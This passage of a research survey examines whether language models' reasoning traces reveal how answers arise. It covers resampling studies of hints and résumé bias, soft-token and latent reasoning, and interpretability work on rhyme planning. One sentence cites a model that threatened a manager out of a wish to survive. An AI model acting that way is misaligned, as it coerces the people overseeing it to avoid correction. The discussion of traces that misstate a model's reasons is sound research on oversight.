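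This is better evidence for nudged reasoning than the hint experiment, because the model could not have started from the answer and justified it afterwards. It also shows how a trace can help produce an answer and still misstate the reasons for it. A detail in the prompt can make the model more likely to consider one condition before another or to stop checking sooner. The words it writes then affect the answer, but they record only which step came next, not what made it more likely. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes reasoning tokens as an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of the computation.

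A strong cue can instead largely settle the answer at the start of a trace. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which most people thought the narrator had behaved badly, and added a cue suggesting otherwise. Agreement with the cue rose from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points fell from 58 to 15 per cent. A series of small nudges, each below that threshold, could also explain the drop, but in the example they plot, the answer was nearly certain from the first step.

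### Bias in résumé screening

Macar and colleagues also applied resampling to Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight résumés on which the model's decisions were mixed. On average, the model chose to interview these candidates 46 per cent of the time.

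For every combination of résumé and name, the researchers generated 500 traces and resampled each trace once from every sentence. A single continuation gives almost no evidence of one sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the effects. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes the most, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Remarks that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it the most, by 5.9 points on one résumé.

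Resampling can separate sentences that influence a decision from those that merely accompany it. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99 per cent of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the outcome because the earlier text had already determined it.

The differences between candidates were largest for names suggesting a Black woman and a White man. Sentences that appeared more often for one of them tended to push the decision toward the overall bias, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between the two candidates. This result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The analysis did not use resampling, so it shows an association but does not test whether the sentences caused the gap.

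Some effects also changed direction between résumés. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified often led to rejection, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences that most favoured an interview for four of the eight résumés. The difference was only about one point each time, so it could be noise, but the sentence may also lead to different arguments in different traces. Either way, it would be risky to build a general list of the model's reasons from eight prompts.

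Choosing prompts with mixed results also limits the findings. Resampling can detect an influence only if the outcome can change, and small influences are easiest to see when a decision is close. If the model always rejects a candidate, the same bias could be present without any sentence appearing to matter. *Thought Anchors* and the hint experiment also used questions whose answers could easily vary. Their results describe how models reason about close decisions and may not apply to those that are nearly certain from the start.

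### Why careful reading is not enough

Resampling takes a lot of compute, but even careful reading may not identify the important sentences in a trace. Du and colleagues found two steps in one trace that both began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested looking for an error. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

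They then asked language models to pick out such steps from the text alone. Fewer than 2 per cent of the steps in a small Qwen model's maths answers had a clear effect. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the data allowed. Training helped with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where trained judges reached about half of that maximum, but on correct traces they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

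The judges may have done better on wrong answers because the decisive step in those traces was often the statement of the answer itself, which is easy to spot. Du and colleagues tested only language models as judges, so a mathematician might do better. But a mathematician would read the same text and know no more about what the model would otherwise have written.

### Whether the actual trace is the one that counts

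One could object that the other traces are irrelevant. The model computed this answer from the trace it had written, and the extra continuations that researchers sampled played no part in that computation.

The trace as a whole contributed to the answer, so it can't be dismissed as decoration, but this doesn't show that any particular reason in it mattered. To find out whether the model threatened the manager because of a wish to survive, we need to know what would have happened without the part of the text that expresses that wish. Similarly, a patient's recovery after taking a pill doesn't show that the pill worked, even though the pill entered the patient's body. Resampling makes the comparison while staying close to the actual case, since every continuation starts from words the model really wrote.

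Even this comparison can't establish whether a detail influenced a particular answer. Bürger and colleagues considered running a prompt with and without the detail and attributing any change in the answer to it. But the model draws tokens at random, so the answer might have changed anyway. Fixing the random numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny change in one distribution can change the rest of the text. The test could even give opposite results for two runs with identical traces. Their method can therefore show that a detail influenced at least 19 per cent of answers, but not which ones.

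The objection is stronger when a trace contains more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a model works out part of a logic problem in one sentence, but would have found the same result another way without it. Resampling then gives the sentence an importance of zero, although the model may have relied on it in the actual run. Du and colleagues accept this consequence for their own measure, which shows how much a step changed the chances of an answer, not whether the step was necessary to the argument. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle answers with several independent causes. To find out what the model used in the actual run, researchers would have to intervene on the network's computation while it processes that trace.

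## Giving a model several candidate tokens at once

Ordinary generation passes only the sampled token to the next step. Some researchers have tried to pass on more by blending several candidates into one input. If the network could work out how the text would continue from each candidate, a single run might replace many sampled traces. That ability would also be direct evidence that a network can process several continuations at once, at least when someone supplies the candidates.

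### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed a version that several later studies have examined. A network stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding, and an ordinary input is always exactly one of these vectors. Soft Thinking feeds in a weighted average instead:

input = Σₖ p(k) × e(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the network has just given token k, and e(k) is that token's embedding. After "The test came back", the input would be 0.53 times the vector for "negative", plus 0.29 times the vector for "positive", and so on. This weighted average is a soft token. In practice, Zhang and colleagues keep only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescale their weights. The model produces its whole reasoning trace this way, then writes its answer with ordinary sampling. The method needs no extra training.

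Their argument for it starts from the sum over traces described earlier, in which the probability of an answer adds up the contributions of every possible trace. For the first token of the trace, they replace that sum with a single computation:

Σₖ p(k) × p(a | k) ≈ p(a | Σₖ p(k) × e(k))

The left side computes the probability of answer a after each token and averages the results, while the right side averages the tokens first and computes the probability once. The two sides are equal if the answer's probability is a linear function of the input vector, but a network with many layers is far from linear. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an answer has a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The left side is 0.58, but if the network responds to the blend as it would to A alone, the right side is 0.9. The argument relies on this approximation at every step,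 so the errors can build up.

A series of soft tokens also leaves out which of the blended tokens belong together. If a model is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles", the first soft token is half "New" and half "Los", and the second is half "York" and half "Angeles". A model that might write "New Angeles" could produce the same two soft tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. QwQ-32B had the largest average gain on maths and science questions, rising 2.48 percentage points from 83.84 to 86.32 per cent. Another model's traces became 22.4 per cent shorter, counting only the problems it solved. Average gains on programming tests were less than one percentage point.

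These results also depend on a rule, Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the next-token entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. The models never saw blended inputs in training, and a long run of them can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to soft tokens, describes a similar collapse. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 76.9 per cent with ordinary sampling, 73.3 with soft tokens alone and 83.3 with soft tokens and Cold Stop. The gain from adding Cold Stop amounts to three problems out of 30, and Zhang and colleagues reported results from the stopping settings that worked best.

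The paper also shows the candidates at each step while QwQ-32B multiplies 43 by 34. At one point the model gives some probability to multiplying by 4 and some to multiplying by 30, and a few tokens later it multiplies by 4. The paper describes this as exploring paths across consecutive steps. But an ordinary model could also give both numbers some probability there, so these probabilities don't show what the network did with the blend.

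### Which candidate the network follows

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested soft tokens on eight sets of maths, science and programming problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column gives results for a variant with added randomness.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
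| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling on all three models. In the procedure Wu and colleagues describe, the reasoning ends when the end marker becomes the most probable token, so the lack of Cold Stop may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

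To see how the network processed the blends, the researchers collected nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B's work on AIME problems. At each step they ran the network with the full soft token, with only its most probable token, and with only its second most probable token. The soft token led to nearly the same next-token distribution as the most probable token alone. The distribution after the soft token often differed from the one after the second most probable token by almost as much as two distributions can.

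This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a soft token with 97 per cent of its weight on one candidate should behave much like that candidate. Wu and colleagues therefore also built balanced blends, weighting the top two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 at points where those tokens led to very different predictions. They used the logit lens to list the top ten tokens at each layer for the blend, and the top five for each candidate alone.

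During the first two or three layers, the blend's list overlapped more and more with both candidates' lists. After that, the overlap with the first candidate's list rose until all five tokens matched. The overlap with the second candidate's list declined but did not reach zero, because the two candidates' lists shared some tokens. So the first candidate had only a modest lead in the input but dominated almost completely by the end of the network. The logit lens shows only what the output stage could decode at each layer, so the second candidate might have survived in some other form, though with little effect on the prediction.

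Wu and colleagues call the consequence the "Greedy Pitfall". At each step, the leading token largely determines the next prediction. They joined the leading tokens from every step and compared the resulting text with the text from greedy decoding. The two were much more similar than greedy and sampled texts are, though they became less similar as the traces got longer.

### Adding randomness

Their remedy is to change the weights at random before blending the tokens. The version that worked best, called Gumbel-Softmax, adds an independent random number g(k) to the logarithm of each token's probability:

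w(k) = exp((log p(k) + g(k)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log p(j) + g(j)) / τ)

The temperature τ sets how evenly the blend spreads its weight across tokens, and Wu and colleagues used 0.5. Suppose the random numbers after "The test came back" are 0.1 for "negative", 1.2 for "positive", 0.3 for "clean" and 0.5 for "late". The weights become 0.26, 0.71, 0.03 and less than 0.01, so "positive" now has the largest weight. The random numbers come from a distribution that gives each token the largest weight exactly as often as ordinary sampling would draw it.

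This explains much of the improvement. For the DeepSeek model, Gumbel-Softmax noise raised accuracy by 7.4 points over plain soft tokens, but ordinary sampling already beat them by 6.4 points. A second kind of noise, which made it harder to produce blends that were both random and well mixed, recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave no consistent advantage over sampling. The remaining gains from Gumbel-Softmax over sampling are between 0.4 and 1.1 points. They may mean that the minor tokens in a blend carry useful information, as Wu and colleagues believe, but that information need not be a second line of reasoning.

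Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, report figures that amount to a test of Zhang and colleagues' approximation. If one soft trace stood in for the whole sum over traces, answers sampled after it would vary as much as answers from many separate traces. Kim and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on school maths, up to 512 attempts at each GSM8K problem:

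| Method | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 47.5 | 89.5 |
| Plain soft tokens | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| Soft tokens with noise | 48.4 | 81.6 |

With plain soft tokens, every attempt at a problem starts from the same trace, and the extra attempts produced almost nothing new. The pattern was the same in a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, which solved 57.5 per cent of the problems in 512 attempts with plain soft tokens, compared with 96.7 per cent with ordinary sampling. Any alternatives the blends contained were almost all gone by the time the model wrote its answer.

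### Blends that are almost one token

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for signs of several candidate tokens in the hidden states of unmodified models. They applied the logit lens at five layers while QwQ-32B solved maths problems. At each layer, the entropy of the resulting token distribution was nearly the same whether the model used soft tokens or wrote an ordinary trace. Every 50 steps, they replaced the current soft token with its most probable token. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

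However, the soft tokens were, on average, already close to single tokens. Their average entropy was 0.18 using natural logarithms, about the same as a two-way split of 95.5% to 4.5%. Replacing such a blend with its main component changes the input very little, so we would expect similar hidden states even from a network that preserves blends perfectly. The test shows that Soft Thinking rarely gives the model a real mixture, but it provides much less evidence about what the model would do with one.

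As a control, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blended randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and fed the blend to Qwen2-1.5B and to a copy of the model with its weights reset to random values. In the trained model, the entropy measured with the logit lens dropped sharply in the last layers, however many tokens the blend contained, while in the random copy it stayed high. They conclude that next-token training makes a model commit to one token near the end of the network.

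The control shows that the narrowing comes from training, not from overly lopsided blends. But entropy here measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be low even when several inputs still have an effect. If a comma is likely after both "Paris" and "Lyon", a network that still represented both cities would also give a comma high probability. The random copy is also a poor example of preserved alternatives, because an untrained network usually produces a spread-out distribution for any input.

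They also tried to reproduce the gains in accuracy. On AIME 2024, soft tokens with Cold Stop scored about 76 per cent, while ordinary generation scored 77.3 per cent. The traces became 7 to 12 per cent shorter, so the original result on length held up better. On MATH500, blending the top three tokens with equal weights lowered accuracy from 97.1 to 94.0 per cent.

When a soft token did contain a real mixture, the candidates were often punctuation marks or prepositions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the example of a blend of "(" and "{", which reflects uncertainty about formatting. The same problem arose in grouping outputs by meaning, because much of the uncertainty about a token is about wording. Even a network that processed such a blend perfectly would not be following two lines of thought.

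### Why a failed blend says little about how outputs arise

These experiments don't show that a language model evaluates only one candidate at a time, because the blend enters the first layer only after the network has finished computing the distribution. How the network processes the blend is a separate question from how many candidates it evaluated beforehand.

During ordinary training, every input is a single token's embedding, so training doesn't teach the network to keep the parts of an averaged embedding separate. Training does reward the network for outputting a good distribution over all possible next tokens, and it might well do this by comparing several candidates. A model that can't keep averaged inputs separate may therefore still compare candidates when it predicts the next token.

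The phrase "single-threaded reasoners" is therefore stronger than the experiments justify. The experiments show that when existing models receive a blend of tokens, the leading token usually determines what happens next. The network might still have represented "negative" and "positive" separately, with different consequences for each, up to the step that produced their probabilities. Studies of ordinary models have found signs of several candidates in hidden states before the model samples a token.

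### Passing on the hidden state

If models fail with blends because they were never trained on them, training should help. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model for latent reasoning, in which the model skips the output stage and sampling and passes the last layer's hidden state back as its next input. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B without the training, the model solved no AIME problems and always ran to the length limit.

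The model trains in stages, starting with problems that have written solutions. In the next stage, a vector replaces the first written step, then two vectors replace the first two, and so on until only vectors separate the question from the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so nobody specifies what the vectors should contain.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and "Every wug is a blicket". The model has to say which of two categories something belongs to. The statements act as one-way links in a directed graph, so the model has to find which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. It is often unclear which link to follow first, so a method that could follow several at once would have an advantage.

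### Searching a graph with one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can solve graph reachability problems by representing many nodes in one vector. For example, the problem might be to determine which of D and F can be reached from R in a graph with the links R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D and E→F.

Each node v has an embedding u(v) of length 1, at right angles to all the others. In the network that Zhu and colleagues construct, the vector after c steps is

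t(c) = (1/√N) × Σ_v u(v)

where the sum runs over the N nodes within c links of the start. Dividing by √N keeps the vector's length at 1. For this graph:

| Step | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1 |
| 1 | R, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | R, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |

The network gets from one row to the next in three operations:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start and end node of each link to the position in the text that marks the link.
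2. In the second layer, the network multiplies the current vector by each link's start node. At step 1, this gives 0.58 for the links that start at R, A or B and 0 for E→F. Attention then adds the end nodes of the links with a positive result, which brings in C and D.
3. A final operation removes any faint traces of other nodes and makes the weights equal again.

The network answers the question by comparing the last vector with the two options. The vector's dot product with D is 0.45 and with F is 0, so the answer is D. The network followed the branches through A and B in the same two steps. A written trace that started with A would have reached a dead end at C and had to backtrack.

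This method needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected nodes. For written traces and a fixed number of layers, the best known upper bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has shown that written traces need this many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave that question open. A written trace can also keep several branches going by listing them ("from R, A or B; from A, C; from B, D"), although this takes more tokens.

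The vector in the proof holds less than the phrase "many lines of thought" suggests, because it records which nodes are reachable but not the routes to them. For example, it records that D is reachable but not that the route goes through B. Two routes to the same node also become indistinguishable once they meet.

### Whether training finds this method

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps, where guessing would get 50 per cent right. The model answered nearly all of them correctly, while a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning got about 75 per cent right, and a 12-layer one got 83 per cent.

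The trained network resembled the one in the proof. At the second step, links from nodes already reached received an average attention score of 0.71, compared with 0.03 for other links. Links from reached nodes that were on the correct route scored 1.72, which suggests that the search gives more weight to promising branches.

The training examples had shown only the correct route, so it is surprising that the model learned to keep the others. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation in a second paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025). It analyses a simplified two-layer model and tracks a number μ that measures how strongly attention favours links that start from nodes already in the current vector. If μ is close to 0, all links get similar attention and the search makes no progress. If μ is very large, nodes with several incoming links far outweigh the rest. A node with two such links has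 a logit of about 2μ and a node with one has about μ, so after softmax the first has exp(μ) times the weight of the second, which is 2.7 times when μ is 1 and 148 times when μ is 5.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with latent steps makes μ rise at first and then keeps it bounded. In earlier analyses of models without latent steps, similar quantities kept growing. With a moderate μ, the model gives comparable weights to several routes when it can't yet determine which is right. This explains how a model could learn to hold several candidates without demonstrations, at least in a task where looking one link ahead is easy and planning the whole route is hard.

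Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, trained models to explicitly represent several candidates at once. One of their tasks is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. After one number the running total can be 2 or −2, and after two it can be 3, 1, −1 or −3. The training target at each step was an average of the embeddings of the possible totals, except at the last step, where it was a single answer.

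Small models trained this way gave better answers in one attempt than models that wrote out one running total at a time, which needed several attempts to match them. But the best number of routes to include depended on the length of the vectors, since short vectors can't keep many totals distinct. Kim and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for superposition in latent reasoning comes from artificial tasks like these, where each state has its own symbol and the possible next states are easy to list.

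### Latent steps that the model doesn't need

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models trained with Coconut rely on their latent steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text, on ProsQA. It scored 99.0 per cent with six latent steps. When they removed all the latent steps and asked for an answer straight after the question, it still scored 96.6 per cent.

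They then measured how strongly the model favoured each node at each step. In a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, the next node on the route ranked highest at first, and the final answer ranked highest at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer ranked highest from the beginning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through the latent steps. The latent steps made a difference on 17 of 500 test puzzles, where no node clearly ranked highest at the start.

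The results were different for models trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Condition | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent steps | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Without latent steps | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

The two-layer model clearly needed its latent steps. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the most weight, but other neighbouring nodes also had substantial weight, as Zhu and colleagues had found. The result was similar when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first trained the model on written solutions to the same puzzles, so training on text prediction is not enough to prevent superposition.

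The drop to 13.8 per cent probably overstates how much the latent steps contribute. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the task, choosing between the two options at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the model must often have named neither. It had learned to predict the first node on the route after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. With no latent steps, it may not have been answering the question.

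The steps helped less in deeper models, and eventually did not help at all. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that a model with enough capacity tends to find a shortcut instead of using the steps. The 12-layer results partly fit this explanation, but that model scored only about 62 per cent with or without the steps, so the shortcut it found worked poorly. Deeper networks may also have been harder to train on this task, which would lower their accuracy.

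It is also unclear how GPT-2's successful shortcut works. To answer 96.6 per cent of these puzzles in one pass, the network has to connect a starting point to a target several links away. It might do this by following a single route, by working backwards from the two options, or by following several routes at once within its 12 layers. We can't tell which from its preferences at the output. The experiment shows that no search happened in the latent steps, but the layers may still have carried one out.

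### Several answers after one latent trace

Latent steps matter more in some other tasks. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied Coconut and a related method called CODI, which trains a model's vectors to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning. They used models with up to 4 billion parameters and six latent steps. Replacing one step with zeros changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of several models' answers to school maths problems, but mostly under 10 per cent of answers to everyday knowledge questions. Some answers may have changed only because zeros are an unfamiliar input.

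Li and colleagues also looked for competing answers within the latent steps. They chose yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs of the same model gave both answers, and measured the support for each answer in two ways. First, they scored "yes" and "no" directly after each latent step, as if the model had to answer there. Second, they placed the hidden state in a separate prompt and read the next-token probabilities. Their superposition score is the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so it is 0.5 for an even split and close to 0 when one answer dominates.

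The first method gave a low score from the first step, as if the model had already chosen an answer, while the second gave a much higher score that fell only at the last step. Li and colleagues infer that the hidden states still contain information about the other answer after the model's output favours one.

That is possible, but the score can't distinguish two rival answers from no answer at all. If the second method could read nothing useful from a hidden state, it might give "yes" and "no" similar probabilities, which would produce a high score. The score's fall at the last step suggests that the method could read the answer by then, but it may have read the earlier steps poorly. A better test would be to change the part of the hidden state that supports "no" and check whether "no" becomes less likely.

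Experiments by Kim and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. With CODI, the small GPT-2 model solved 37.9 per cent of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 76.3 per cent at least once in 512, although all the attempts at a problem followed the same latent trace. So the same CODI trace can lead to different answers, unlike a plain soft trace. Kim and colleagues' own method trains a model on several correct solutions to each problem and generates a new latent trace for every attempt. It solved 78.6 per cent of the problems at least once in 512 attempts per problem, slightly more than CODI, and did much better on harder maths.

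When they reused one trace for all the attempts, however, the average fell only from 54.7 to 54.0 per cent across three arithmetic tests, and from 39.8 to 38.5 per cent across three harder tests. Most of the variety therefore came from sampling the answer, not from having different traces. A single trace might allow this because it encodes several worked-out solutions. It might also contain only a rough idea of the answer, in which case 512 attempts give the model many chances to guess the right number.

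## Looking for several candidates inside the network

The experiments with soft tokens and latent steps used unusual inputs or training. Researchers have also looked for several candidates in the hidden states of ordinary models that write one token at a time, and some have changed one candidate to see whether the output changes to match.

### Rhyme words before the line

A model writing a couplet could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could think of possible rhymes beforehand and write towards one of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to improvise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

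The neurons of a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. Many features match something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers trace which features activate which others to diagram the steps that lead to a token. Because the diagram describes the substitute, they check it by changing the same features in the original model.

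On the newline token between the two lines, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them, and they went on to raise the probability of their own words at the end of the next line. Three tests followed:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words in the middle of the line changed along with the ending.
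- When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature found in another poem, the ending changed, but only if they did this at the newline. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

Suppressing one candidate gives the best evidence of rivals. Injecting "green" shows that the newline can carry a plan, but the model had not been considering that word. "Habit" was already active before the intervention, and it took over when its rival was suppressed. The processing claim requires two candidates in the hidden states at once, each with its own effect on the output, and this result comes close to showing that.

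However, the candidates are single words. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network had already generated the line about a powerful habit while it was generating the one about a rabbit. It had a second candidate for the final word, and after the intervention it generated a line that led to it, one token at a time.

It is also unclear how common such plans are. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, there may have been no plan, or the transcoder may have missed it. They say their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. One line printed with the successful injections of "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as the word.

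### When a readable word counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that being able to predict a later word from a model's hidden states with a probe does not necessarily mean the model planned that word. For example, a probe could predict far ahead the tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the task needs no planning. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", yet it can write the next word, "is", without using that information.

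They therefore set two conditions. The representation must cause the planned word to appear later, and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word. Both conditions are causal, so testing them requires an intervention.

The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", needs "an" before it, so a model has to identify the noun before it can reliably choose the article. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

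Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned noun to zero in the cases the models got right, and multiplied them by five in the cases the models got wrong. Removing the features made "an" less likely and boosting them made it more likely, while the effects on "a" were close to zero. That makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs the planned noun only to choose "an".

Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" passes through other features, including some that promote articles. Repeating the interventions with all other features held fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output, made the effects much weaker. The influence therefore doesn't come mainly from the feature pointing in nearly the same direction as the output for "an".

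Smaller models sometimes represented the noun or number but failed to use it. Given a sentence in which four of five dogs had left, they could compute that one remained and still write "there are 1 dog". A probe would have found the number in those models, even though the number had not affected the verb.

These experiments show that a future word can shape an earlier one, but they examined one planned word at a time, so they don't show whether a model holds competing candidates at the same time. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified what to rhyme with in advance, but even the largest seldom planned far ahead.

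### Rhyme plans in open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler tool to look for rhyme plans in 23 open models. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a new line should change the rhyme from one sound to the other.

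Changing the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in every model. All but the models worst at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. In one example from Gemma2 9B, the second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A change in the last word doesn't by itself show that the model had picked an ending in advance, though. The model may now process the first line as if it had ended in "pain", and it needs that information to rhyme whether or not it has picked an ending. The words between the two rhymes are better evidence. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had led towards that rhyme. After steering,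 the rest of the line led towards the new rhyme instead.

Changing the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads, which move information between positions, accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples. They read from the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but usually affected the output only near the end of that line. This looks more like storing the required sound for use near the end of the line than like forming a finished plan.

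In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the newline in four smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, injecting a rhyme word's feature at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not produce the rhyme at the end of the line. The injection had made only the next token more likely.

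A feature found with a transcoder might not be the one that carries the plan, so Jacopin also ran a test that didn't use features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and replaced the Gemma model's hidden states at one poem's newline, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The other poem's rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The test could have detected a shift in as few as 1.4 per cent of lines.

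The hidden states at the two newlines did differ, so the newline contained some trace of how the third line had ended, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme. The replacement left the last word's own hidden states unchanged, though, so later tokens could still get the rhyme from there, as they partly do in Gemma2 9B. Jacopin's result therefore counts against a plan stored at the newline in this small model, but leaves open whether one exists elsewhere. Jacopin calls it a boundary condition on the Claude finding, not a refutation.

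Jacopin's controls also show how an intervention can mislead. Injecting a feature at the last token before the rhyme changed the word in two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, raising the new word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85. Random features had much smaller effects, but these were also largest at that position. A feature that makes a word more likely is most effective just before the output, regardless of where the network itself chooses the word.

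The Claude result is still the only one of these with two specific rival words. The open models instead represent a rhyming sound, which rules out most endings but leaves dozens. A network that represents "-ight" has narrowed its options without representing "light", "night" and "sight" separately.

### Rival answers on the way to an answer

Some questions need an intermediate answer that never appears in the text. To name the first letter of the colour of an apple, a network has to get from the apple to a colour and from the colour to a letter. Apples can be red or green, so the network could pick one colour or carry both forward.

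Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) reported signs of the latter in *Distributional Reasoning in LLMs*. They could read a set of possible intermediate answers in the middle layers, and a matching set of final answers received more weight at the output. A linear map from the first set to the second described the second reasoning step well. They took this as evidence of parallel reasoning paths. The pattern also held when the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, so it does not show that the reasoning succeeded. The statistical match between the two sets also does not establish that each intermediate answer caused its counterpart.

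Lindsey and colleagues give causal evidence for the intermediate step, though with only one candidate. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which skipped Texas, operated at the same time but supported the same answer.

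Similarly, to add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path, worked out its last digit along another, and combined the results to get 95. These computations ran in parallel, but they were parts of a single line of thought. Evidence that a network does several things at once is therefore not enough to show that it considers rival answers.

A medical example comes closer to showing several candidates inside the network. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, although the word did not appear in the prompt, and so were features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the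 pre-eclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

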